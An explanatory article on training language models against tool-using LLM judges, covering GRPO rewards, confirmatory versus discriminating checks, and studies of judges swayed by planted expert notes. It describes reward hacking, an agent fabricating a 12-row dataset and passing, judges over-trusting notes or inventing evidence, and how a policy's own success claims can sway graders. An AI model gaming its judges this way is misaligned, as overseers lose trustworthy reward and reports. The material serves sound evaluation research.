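# Training language models against tool-using judges whose checks mostly confirm

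## Tool-using judges and how their verdicts become rewards

Developers of language models often use one model to grade another's output, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. A judge can compare finished systems or take part in training. In training, it scores the model's outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A verifier is anything that scores the policy's outputs for correctness, such as a fixed program, a test suite or another language model. For an arithmetic problem, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers. A simple comparison like this usually can't check a bug fix or a research summary, so developers use a judge as a cheap substitute for an expert reader.

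A tool-using judge gathers evidence before it scores. It may search the web, run code, query a database or open the files that the policy claims to have written.

### Why judges have tools

A plain judge receives only a prompt and a response. If an agent reports that it has saved a chart in a results folder, the judge can assess the report but cannot open the folder to check. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists this inability to check against the world as one of the main limits of plain judges, along with bias and shallow, single-pass reasoning. A second survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), defines the alternative as an evaluator that runs checks and considers their results before giving a verdict.

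The name comes from Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues' *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). They wrote 55 software-development tasks with 365 requirements, had three code-writing agents attempt them, and compared the judges' verdicts on each requirement with the consensus of three human evaluators. A judge that could map the project and find and read its files agreed with the humans about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a plain judge. When they added the judge's components one by one for one of the three agents, agreement rose from 65% with no access to the project to 76% with a map of it, 82% once the judge could also read files, and 90% once it could also locate the files a requirement referred to. The whole evaluation cost about $31, against an estimated $1,300 for the human evaluators.

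The direction of the remaining errors matters for training. In a test without access to the agent's logs, the human consensus was that an agent called GPT-Pilot had met 45% of the requirements. The plain judge put the figure at 13% and the tool-using judge at 53%. Tools mostly stopped the judge from failing finished work, but left a smaller net error toward acceptance. Zhuge and colleagues still recommend such judges as a source of reward signals, though they did not train a model on one.

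Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested tools on a wider range of material. Their judges used a web-based fact checker and a code interpreter to pick the better of two responses, on pairs where the right choice was known. On long factual answers with planted errors, agreement with the right choice rose from 63% to 81% for a judge with a minimal prompt, but only from 78% to 80% for one with an elaborate prompt. On competition programming problems, it rose from 31% to 71% for one judge and from 38% to 72% for another. (Without tools, these judges did worse than chance because they tended to prefer wrong solutions written by GPT-4 to correct reference solutions.) On hard maths word problems the results were mixed, with agreement staying near 56%. On easy coding tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored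 above 97%, the tools lowered agreement by up to 9%. These judges ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-class models, so the agreement figures are out of date. The finding that tools help "in many, but not all, cases" is less likely to be out of date, because some of its causes have little to do with the model's strength. For instance, the code interpreter can write its own unit tests, but only its last conclusion reaches the final verdict, so nothing later in the process would reveal that the tests were poorly chosen.

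### From a task to a reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of date ranges, each with a first and a last day, and merges any ranges that have a day in common. The policy writes this:

```python
def merge(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
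        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function sorts the ranges by start date and walks through them. When a range begins before the previous one ends, the function extends the previous one; otherwise it starts a new entry. The policy made one mistake, writing `<` where the comparison should be `<=`. A booking from 1 to 5 March and another from 5 to 9 March both include 5 March, so the function should return a single range from 1 to 9 March, but it returns two ranges.

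The judge receives the task, the code and a sandbox, which is a sealed environment where it can run programs. It does not receive a list of tests, so it has to choose which inputs to try and work out the right answer to each. Say it picks the ranges 1–10 March and 5–15 March and expects the code to merge them into 1–15 March, which it does. The judge then tries two ranges a month apart and gets both back unchanged, which is also correct.

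The judge eventually has to stop checking. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge moves about a simulated world and tests a character with requests such as fetching a coffee. It stops when the evidence supports a verdict and satisfies preset stopping rules. For a short function, two clean results and a glance at the code could easily seem like enough evidence. The judge's verdict is "correct", and the training program converts it into a number, here 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

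From then on the algorithm works with the number. The record of which inputs the judge tried, and which it left out, stays behind.

### The policy update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for the last step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek-R1 later applied it at larger scale, according to *OR Else* (2026). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers that the policy gives to the same prompt.

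For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. An output that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. An output below the average becomes less likely.

If a group of eight attempts at the date function contains four correct versions, two with the `<` mistake and two that crash, the judge with the two tests above passes six of them. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six has an advantage of about +0.58 and each crashing version about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the two flawed functions as strongly as the four correct ones. If the judge adds one test with ranges that share only an end date, only the four correct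 versions pass. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, and each flawed function has an advantage of −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

Nothing else in the formula could have reversed it, because the advantage depends only on what the reward function returns, as *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explains. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token in an output (tokens are the word fragments from which a model builds text), whatever that token contributed. The mistaken `<` therefore gets as much credit as the sorting step that the policy got right. If all eight versions pass, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the optimization signal fades, so the prompt neither reinforces the mistake nor corrects it.

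GRPO limits changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the effect of any large change in an output's probability, and it penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard way to curb over-optimization of a reward model. The penalty can slow the spread of a flawed pattern, but it applies to sound patterns in the same way because it measures only distance from the reference model.

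Reward hacking occurs when a policy's outputs score higher without a matching rise in the quality that the score should measure. It happens when some flawed outputs score well and training makes them more common, and it requires no intent by the policy. In the example, the judge gives the function with the `<` mistake a reward of 1, but its true reward, the score that an exact measure of the task would give, is 0. Findeis and colleagues list this among the risks of their own method, noting that reliance on AI judges could produce models that are overfit to those judges.

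### Checks that confirm and checks that discriminate

The judge's first test, on 1–10 March and 5–15 March, was reasonable, since a function that failed it would be badly broken. But many wrong functions pass it. These include the version with the strict comparison, one that doesn't sort its input, and one that always keeps the end date of the range that starts later, even when the other range ends after it. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and each causes a failure on a different input.

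| Input (all dates in March) | Strict comparison | No sorting | Keeps the later range's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10, then 5–15 | passes | passes | passes |
| 1–5, then 5–9 | fails | passes | passes |
| 5–15, then 1–10 | passes | fails | passes |
| 1–20, then 5–10 | passes | passes | fails |

The test in the first row is a confirmatory check: a correct output would pass it, and so would most of the wrong outputs that a policy is likely to write. A discriminating check is one that correct outputs tend to pass and wrong ones tend to fail. The test in the second row is discriminating for the strict comparison, but for the other two mistakes it is as uninformative as the first. So a check discriminates only relative to some set of errors, and to choose a good one, a judge needs an idea of how this particular output might be wrong. The number of tests is a poor measure of how well they discriminate,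 since ten more pairs like the one in the first row would not help detect any of the three mistakes.

### Positive tests

Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since Wason (1960) described what became known as the 2-4-6 task in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. The experimenter tells participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. To find the rule, they propose other triples and hear whether each one fits. Most people soon suspect something like "numbers that go up by two" and propose 6, 8, 10 or 20, 22, 24. The hidden rule is "numbers in increasing order", so every triple that goes up by two fits. To discover the mistake, a person has to try a triple that the suspected rule excludes, such as 2, 4, 7. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which measures the same habit in language models, reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants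 got the rule right at their first announcement and 21 eventually did.

Wason thought his participants were seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people instead follow a positive test strategy, in which they examine cases where they expect the property of interest to be present. This differs from avoiding evidence against a hypothesis, because a positive test can come back negative. Whether a positive test can reveal an error depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Positive tests never expose a hypothesis that is too narrow, as in Wason's task, but they are the only tests that expose one that is too broad. For example, someone who believes the rule is "goes up by two" when it is really "consecutive even numbers" will learn of the mistake by proposing 1, 3, 5. If the hypothesis and the true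 rule only partly overlap, either kind of test can reveal the error.

They also showed that positive tests are often the better bet. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out a share of about the same size. Write $z^+$ for the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and $z^-$ for the chance that a negative test does (a negative test being one on a case where the hypothesis predicts that the property is absent). Then

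$$z^+ \approx z^- \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The hypothesis wrongly includes about as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, but when the property is rare, the wrongly included cases sit in a small set and the wrongly excluded ones are scattered over a large one. If one case in ten has the property, a positive test is nine times as likely to turn up a mistake as a negative one. To check a theory about who catches a rare disease, for example, it makes sense to look first at the people the theory places at risk. Klayman and Ha's main concern is to test the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether or not those tests are positive.

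The date function is a case where positive tests are useless. It merges two ranges only when they share more than an end date, but the task calls for merging them whenever they share any day. The function's rule is narrower than the correct one, just as "goes up by two" is narrower than "increasing". Every pair it merges should be merged, so tests on those pairs will always pass. The mistake appears only if the judge tests two ranges that share just an end date, which the function leaves separate. The judge's negative test used two ranges a month apart, so it missed the mistake too. If the policy had made the opposite mistake and merged ranges with a one-day gap between them, checking the pairs that the function merges could have caught it.

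A tool-using judge may also be biased, and Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that access to tools does not remove these biases. But the failure in the date example can happen without bias. A judge can run every test it reports and read every result correctly, and still choose checks that cannot expose the error.

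## How a judge's checks come to favour confirmation

A judge can pick a useless test by accident, as happened with the date function, and confirmation bias makes this more likely. A judge has this bias when it chooses, reads or weighs evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis it already holds or that someone has suggested to it.

The bias can enter at three points. When the judge chooses a check, it may pick one that would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. When it reads the result, it may play down anything that doesn't fit. And when it decides whether to continue, it may stop at the first sign of agreement. It matters which of these has happened, because better tests would help a judge that chooses weak ones but probably not one that disregards the results of good ones.

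The evidence on how models choose checks comes from guessing games, in which they test their own ideas instead of someone else's work. Real judging tasks provide the evidence on how they read the results and when they stop checking, but the judge's instructions in those tasks included a deliberately misleading hint.

### Choosing what to check

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's 2-4-6 task into a game for language models. Each model played 80 games of 45 rounds. In each round, the model states its current guess at the hidden rule and then tests another triple. One game starts from −9, 55, −71. All three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. Any of those four facts could be the hidden rule, so the model has to design tests that distinguish between them.

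To count confirming proposals, the researchers had a second model translate each guess into a short Python function, then ran it on the player's next triple. If the function returned "true", the guess predicted that the triple would fit, and they counted the proposal as compatible. Otherwise they counted it as incompatible. They checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

The eleven "models" in the study are eight models, three of which (all Qwen3) were tested both with and without reasoning before each answer. All eleven versions made more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios ranging from about seven to five to about seven to one. They found the hidden rule in 6% to 73% of games, and versions that made a larger share of incompatible tests tended to find it more often.

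Qwen3-32B chose a more one-sided set of tests when it reasoned before answering, going from one incompatible test for every two compatible ones to one for every seven. Its success rate still rose from 33% to 41%, so it seems to have got better at working out the rule from the evidence it had.

A compatible test can expose a guess that is too broad, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, so it isn't always a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this and rely on their hidden rules being broad, which most but not all are. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) addresses this problem by drawing the starting examples from a small category inside the hidden one. In one game, the examples are a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and the hidden category is "animal". A player who guesses "vertebrate" can discover the mistake only by naming something outside that guess, such as an insect.

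Across twelve models, those that made a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). Models without extended reasoning made 66–82% positive tests and won 33–41% of their games, while GPT-5.2-Chat made 27% positive tests and won 75%. So some newer reasoning models mostly avoid positive testing in a game where it hurts their chances of winning. Two small reasoning models had the lowest success rates, 12% and 21%.

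### Prompts and training that change the choice

Correlations like these could just mean that better models do everything better. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to change the choice of tests directly, with two prompts they adapted from psychological studies of people.

The first prompt, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick one feature of the example, build a triple with the opposite feature and see whether it still fits. If it does, the feature probably doesn't matter. The other prompt, Dual-Goal, tells the model to find two rules, one for triples called DAX, which fit the original hidden rule, and one for triples called MED, which don't. The feedback after each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A triple that doesn't fit the DAX rule no longer looks like a miss, because it is an example of the MED rule, which the model also has to find.

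Among the six versions that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. (The 56% in the paper's abstract matches the average of the two.) Both prompts also increased the share of incompatible tests. Among the five versions without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success only from 19% to 25%, Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%, and neither prompt significantly changed the balance of tests. Models may need to reason before answering for this kind of advice to help.

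The researchers then tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. They collected 72,000 test turns from a teacher model that had the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and trained a student model to produce the same turns without the prompt. They kept turns from games the teacher lost, because they wanted the student to learn how to explore.

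Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own prompted outputs. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% after the same kind of training, a gain just short of statistical significance, and to 59% when trained on the prompted 32B model's outputs instead. Some of the gain to 59% came from having a stronger teacher, since training on the 32B model's outputs without the special prompt raised the 8B model to 44%.

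The training carried over unevenly to other tasks. In the Blicket test, the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine and whether it takes any of them, all of them or exactly one. The distilled 32B model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, while that of the 8B model distilled from its own outputs barely changed. The 8B model gained more on hard maths problems, where the researchers told the model when its answer was wrong and allowed up to five retries. With retries, the distilled 8B model solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition set, against 33% for the original. It also improved from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The 32B model's gains on the maths problems were small and not statistically significant.

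These results suggest that a model's way of testing ideas is partly a habit that training can change. They don't show how often a judge tests badly. Unlike a judge, the model gets reliable feedback after every test in the games, and in the maths tasks it already knows that its last answer was wrong.

It isn't clear that either prompt would have helped the judge in the date example. The opposite of two heavily overlapping ranges is two ranges far apart, which the judge had already tried. Dual-Goal looks more promising because it would have the judge describe both the ranges that should merge and the ranges that should stay separate. Descriptions such as "share at least one day" and "share no day" suggest testing ranges that share exactly one day. But Jhaveri and colleagues tested these prompts only on players of the games.

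### Reading the result

Brown and colleagues studied judges that examined an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, and used tools to inspect the files, databases or web pages the agent had worked with. The four judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The five datasets covered database changes, file organization, web research, command-line tasks and, in SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes in real software projects. A deterministic check supplied the correct verdict for each run.

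Each judge first examined a run three times without a hint, and the researchers took its majority verdict. They then added a one-sentence hint to the judge's system prompt and had it judge the run three more times. In the hint, they told the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached a conclusion, always the opposite of the judge's own, but they gave no evidence. A harmful flip is a verdict that was correct without the hint and wrong with it.

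The note overturned 38% of the Opus judge's correct verdicts (287 of 747), which is the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. The pooled figures were about 28% for GPT-OSS, 24% for Qwen and 11% for Sonnet. Results for individual datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified to 77% for Qwen on the database tasks, though that last figure rests on only 47 verdicts. Even a remark from someone who claimed to have only skimmed the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

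A judge's accuracy without the note was a poor guide to how well it resisted the note. A developer choosing by that accuracy would have picked the Opus judge, which was the most accurate of the four, at 76%, but also the most easily swayed. Its accuracy would have dropped to 47% if the note had appeared only where its verdict was right. Sonnet's would have dropped from 75% to 67%.

In one database task from these runs, an agent had to add 200 customers to a table. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows, checked several required fields, compared some records with the task data and passed the run. When the note gave an expert's claim that the agent had failed, the judge ran the same kinds of checks and found the same 200 correct rows. It then wrote that it needed to reconcile this with the expert's claim, ran more queries and found nothing wrong, but it still failed the run and listed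 the expert's opinion among its evidence. The judge's choice of checks was sound, since a botched migration would have failed them.

The researchers sorted the harmful flips into three types. In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion in its own words and then reverses it to match the note. In hallucination, it makes up evidence or a requirement to justify the new verdict. In under-investigation, it searches less well than it did without the note and stops at the first sign that the note is right.

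A panel of three language models compared the runs with and without the note and assigned each flip to a type. The flips came from verdicts on a range of questions, including the quality of the work and whether it succeeded. Over-trust accounted for 75% of the Opus judge's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly over the three types. Three people also labelled 97 flips in verdicts on task success, without seeing the panel's labels. By majority, they labelled 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. Over-trust was the most common type in both sets of labels, but the panel labelled 26 of the 97 flips as hallucination and the people labelled only 9, so the panel's figures for hallucination are probably too high.

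It can be hard to tell whether a judge has read evidence harshly or invented it. In a file-sorting task, a judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders, then failed the run on the speculation that the official grader might look in a different directory. This counted as hallucination. In a research task, an agent had described a museum's erhu, a two-stringed Chinese fiddle, as a huqin, which is the family of instruments the erhu belongs to. The judge looked up this relationship and reported it correctly both with and without the note. It usually accepted the broader name as close enough without the note, but treated the name as a factual error with it. This counted as over-trust because the judge had added no facts and had only changed how strictly it read the criterion.

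### Deciding when to stop

A check that stops too early can look almost identical to a thorough one up to the point where the judge should have continued. One agent was supposed to analyse a company database with records of about 300,000 employees, but it instead created its own tables with 12 made-up rows and analysed those. The output tables were well formed and followed the required categories.

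Without a note, the judge inspected these tables, then counted the rows in the company's real ones. It found 240,124 current salaries where the agent had analysed 12, and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming that the agent had met every requirement, the judge began the same way but stopped after inspecting the made-up tables. It used 11 tool calls instead of 30 and gave a score of 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created the data, but called this a minor concern.

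The checks the judge ran were confirmatory. It found well-formed tables with matching row counts, which a real analysis would have produced just as this fake one did. Counting the company's own records would have distinguished the two, but the judge skipped that check because it already had enough evidence to agree with the note.

More investigation was not consistently associated with fewer harmful flips. For the open-weight judges, longer runs went with fewer harmful flips (correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen). For the Claude judges, they went with more (+0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet).

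The failure types suggest why. When an open-weight judge flips after a short run, it has often stopped before the decisive check, which it might have reached with a few more turns. The Claude judges usually reach that check, then spend extra turns trying to resolve the conflict between their evidence and the expert's claim. They often end up accepting the claim, as in the customer migration. A long run can therefore be a sign of this conflict.

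That explanation fits the examples, but none of these correlations accounts for more than about 7% of the variation in flips. The researchers also observed how many turns each judge took rather than setting the number, so a difficult task could have led to both a longer run and an uncertain verdict that is easier to overturn. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder won't fix the problem. This is plausible given how often these judges overrule good evidence, but testing it would take an experiment that sets how much the judges investigate.

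### Confirming failure and confirming success

Most of the examples so far show a judge condemning good work, and this is not because of how the examples were selected. Brown and colleagues compared two kinds of notes, those that claimed failure and those that claimed success. The table's middle column gives the share of correct "pass" verdicts that changed to "fail", and the last column gives the share of correct "fail" verdicts that changed to "pass".

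| Dataset | Note claims failure | Note claims success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres (databases) | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem (files) | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search (web research) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, claims of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than claims of success did. With SWE-bench Verified excluded, this was also true of each judge separately. For Opus and Qwen, for example, the rates were 55% for claims of failure and 24% for claims of success.

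Confirmation bias makes a judge lenient only when the hypothesis it confirms is that the output is right. In both columns the judge favours a hypothesis that came from someone else, but this lets bad outputs pass only in the last column. If the hypothesis is that the output is wrong, the same bias makes the judge too strict. Training on its scores would then withhold reward from correct outputs, which wastes good attempts and can push the policy away from them, but doesn't by itself make it common for wrong outputs to pass.

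One likely reason for the imbalance is that failing a run is easier to justify than passing it. A single unmet requirement is enough to fail a run, and most long work contains something debatable, such as a loosely named instrument. To pass a run after finding a real defect, the judge has to argue that the defect doesn't matter.

SWE-bench Verified may be the exception because the agents that attempted its bug fixes had usually run tests that passed, so the judge has apparent evidence of success before it checks anything. Brown and colleagues suspect that it is hard to get a judge to discount a passing test, and that the models may have seen this well-known benchmark during training. No experiment has tested either explanation yet, and the 36% comes from relatively few failed runs because most runs in this dataset succeeded. Still, agents in code training often submit a patch along with their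 own passing tests, and this is the only setting in the study where judges were more easily led towards acceptance.

A judge that suspects failure can also search better. One agent claimed that a director's published list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The live page was blocked. Without a note, the judge found the claim plausible and passed the work. When told in a note that the work had failed, it looked for an archived copy and found that the film wasn't on the list. Both verdicts came after 40 tool calls, but only the judge with the note had run a check that would expose a false claim.

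Brown and colleagues call it a helpful flip when the note turns a wrong verdict into a right one. Their panel attributed 33% of these flips to a better investigation, 38% to a new reading of the same evidence and 29% to lucky deference. So suggesting to a judge that something is wrong sometimes leads it to run a discriminating check, but sometimes only changes its verdict. A later section covers judges that learn to look for counterexamples and have to produce one.

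### What sets the hypothesis

A judge's own prompt can give it an initial opinion, even if nobody plants a false note. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, asks each question in versions that name either the correct answer or a wrong one. It attributes the effect of this wording to the model reasoning from the assumption in the question, rather than giving in to social pressure. An instruction to "confirm that the fix works" could influence a judge in the same way, even though it mentions no expert.

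The wording of a suggestion also matters. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, depending on the dataset, and recorded which kinds it marked as present. They then added a note and measured its effect as a share of the kinds Sonnet had left unmarked. If Sonnet had marked two of seven kinds and the note led it to mark all seven, the effect would be 100%.

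A note stating as fact that the errors were present had an effect of 65%, compared with 22% for a note that flagged the same errors for checking. In a separate comparison of how confident the note sounded, the effect was 62% with "definitely" and 22% with "possibly". These runs had failed, and there was no answer key for the individual kinds of error, so some of the newly marked errors may have been real. But it is hard to see why a more confident adverb would help Sonnet find real errors.

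An earlier review can also tilt a judge's checks toward confirmation. A developer may have a cheap model sort runs first and pass its labels to a more expensive judge. The effect was 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier language-model judge. Even 38% is large enough that two judges in a row shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

For training, the most important source of suggestion is probably the output itself. Agents commonly finish by reporting what they have done, and a policy under training has an incentive to report success. Brown and colleagues tested their strongest note in different positions. Its effect was 77% in the system prompt, 66% in a user message at the end of the trajectory and 43% as one of the agent's own turns. Repeating it in 25 turns scattered through the trajectory gave 42%. A suggestion inside the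 trajectory therefore had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions, and repetition didn't make up the difference.

Applying this result to a policy's claims of success takes some inference. In the placement test, the note always asserted errors, Sonnet was the only judge, and the outcome was the number of errors it marked. A claim of success points in the opposite direction, in which judges were mostly harder to move. But a policy's report will usually be present and claim success, whereas a reviewer's note may appear only occasionally and could point in either direction. The policy also writes its own report, so training can change the wording if some wordings earn higher scores.

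A judge can also take its hypothesis from other parts of the output. A judge that reads a faulty program before writing tests may copy the program's assumptions into the tests, and one that checks a claim may build its search query from the claim's words.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Brown and colleagues tried four interventions on the Sonnet judge, with the expert's note in the system prompt:

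- The guard instruction is one added line. It warns the judge that any earlier review or stated outcome in its input may be unreliable, and tells it to reach its own conclusion.
- The cite-evidence checklist has the judge work out the requirements for itself and name a specific observation in support of each.
- The learned skill is a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs. It tells the judge to rerun tests, try edge cases and ignore earlier verdicts.
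- The sufficiency gate is a second pass without tools. It reviews each "fail" verdict and overturns any that doesn't cite a specific observed failure.

| Intervention | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Cite-evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% |

The guard instruction did best and adds almost no overhead. The checklist sounds more rigorous but barely reduced harmful flips. This makes sense if over-trust is the main problem, because Sonnet usually had the evidence already and needed a reason to keep relying on it. The gate reviews only "fail" verdicts, so it cannot catch an output the judge wrongly passed, which is the more dangerous error in training.

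The 5% result with the guard instruction is probably optimistic, since the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see. The instruction covers any stated outcome anywhere in the input, so in principle it applies to a policy's own claim of success, but the researchers tested it only against the expert's note.

It also cut helpful flips from 30% to 12%. Many helpful flips were lucky deference or a new reading of old evidence, so losing them does not make the judge a worse investigator. But some of the lost flips may have been like the archived film list, where the note prompted a check that the judge would otherwise have skipped. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against simply hiding earlier verdicts from the judge. They would prefer that the judge treat an earlier verdict as a claim to investigate, and give it weight only if the judge's own evidence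 agrees. None of the four interventions got the judge to do this.

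## What a passed check is worth once outputs are selected for passing

A passed check is evidence that an output is correct only if wrong outputs tend to fail it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that half of a policy's outputs are correct, and that a judge's check passes 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The probability that a passing output is correct is then

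$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.50 \times 0.95}{0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

The pass raised the probability that the output is correct from 0.50 to only 0.61. A check that passed 10% of wrong outputs instead of 60% would have raised it to about 0.90.

### Five checks, or one check five times

Extra checks help if they are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance that a correct output passes the next, or the chance that a wrong one does. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Passing five of these weak checks multiplies the odds by about 10, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.91, about as much as passing the single discriminating check does.

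If all five checks test the same thing, for example if a judge tries the date function on five pairs of heavily overlapping ranges, the last four passes add no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.61.

Adding judges runs into the same problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier judges count for about two independent votes. With the made-up rates above, nine independent passes would give a probability of 0.98, but two would give only 0.71.

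The 60% in the example is also an average over the wrong outputs the policy writes, so it can change even if the check stays the same. If training replaces wrong outputs that fail with wrong outputs that pass, the figure rises. Once it reaches 95%, correct and wrong outputs pass equally often, so a pass doesn't change the probability that an output is correct.

Training also requires many verdicts, which favours verifiers that are easy to run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies and finds that a high score is generally less informative about the task as verdicts become easier to produce and more frequent.

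### Training as reweighting

A simple model shows how training can raise the pass rate of wrong outputs. Sort the policy's possible outputs for a prompt into types. Type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the outputs and has an expected reward $r_i$, which is the rate at which the judge accepts it. Each update multiplies every share by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

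$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i \, e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j p_j \, e^{\eta r_j}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this form as the best update under a penalty for moving away from the current policy. It uses GRPO's advantage in place of the reward in the formula above. Subtracting the group mean makes no difference, since it changes every type's factor equally, and dividing by the standard deviation only changes the effective step size. When steps are small, the rule becomes the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads if it does better than the current average.

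Now take three types. The judge accepts correct outputs 95% of the time. It also accepts wrong-but-passing outputs, such as the function with the `<` mistake, 95% of the time. It accepts plainly wrong outputs, such as functions that crash, 10% of the time. On an easier task, the policy starts with 30% correct, 5% wrong-but-passing and 65% plainly wrong outputs. On a harder one it starts with 1%, 5% and 94%. (All of these numbers are again illustrations.)

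In both cases the plainly wrong outputs disappear. Each update multiplies the shares of correct and wrong-but-passing outputs by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. That ratio is six to one on the easier task, where the policy ends up 86% correct, and one to five on the harder task, where it ends up 17% correct and 83% wrong-but-passing. The average reward on the harder task rises from 0.15 to 0.95, the same final value as on the easier task, so a developer could not tell from the final reward which run had gone badly.

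On the harder task, the judge gives the right verdict on 86% of outputs at the start but only 20% by the end, even though the judge itself never changes. The share of wrong outputs it accepts rises from 14% to 95%.

### When the judge slightly prefers the wrong output

Suppose the judge accepts correct outputs only 90% of the time, perhaps because it misjudges some that take an unusual approach. Wrong-but-passing outputs now have an advantage of five percentage points, which compounds with every update, so in the long run the share of correct outputs goes to zero on both tasks.

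With a step size of 0.1, the share of correct outputs on the easier task first rises from 30% to about 80% over 63 updates, as the plainly wrong outputs disappear. It then falls to 50% after about 360 updates and to 4% after 1,000. On the harder task it peaks at 12%. A developer who evaluated the policy at update 60 would correctly conclude that training against this judge had helped.

The early gain is real, and there is good reason to expect it. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, training or searching with a verifier beats imitating worked solutions. One condition is that the starting model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions that score above its own average. But wrong outputs that pass the checks also score above average, so the process that makes good solutions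 more common makes these wrong outputs more common too.

Rad and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from a model in which all wrong outputs share one false-positive rate. The direction of training then depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong ones. If $J$ is above zero, wrong outputs die out eventually and the errors only slow things down. If it is below zero, correct outputs die out.

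The three-type example is consistent with this. On the easier task, $J$ starts at 0.74, but the false-positive rate rises as wrong-but-passing outputs replace plainly wrong ones. When that rate reaches 0.90, $J$ is zero and the correct share peaks. Rad and colleagues allow for rates that change in this way, and note that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. Measuring $J$ before training therefore can't guarantee how training will end.

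### Hard tasks and relative acceptance

When the judge accepts correct outputs and wrong-but-passing ones equally, the final accuracy depends on their ratio at the start. Accuracy is lowest on hard tasks because correct outputs are rare there, while plausible mistakes may be as common as on easier tasks. The training experiments in the next section include a test of prompt difficulty.

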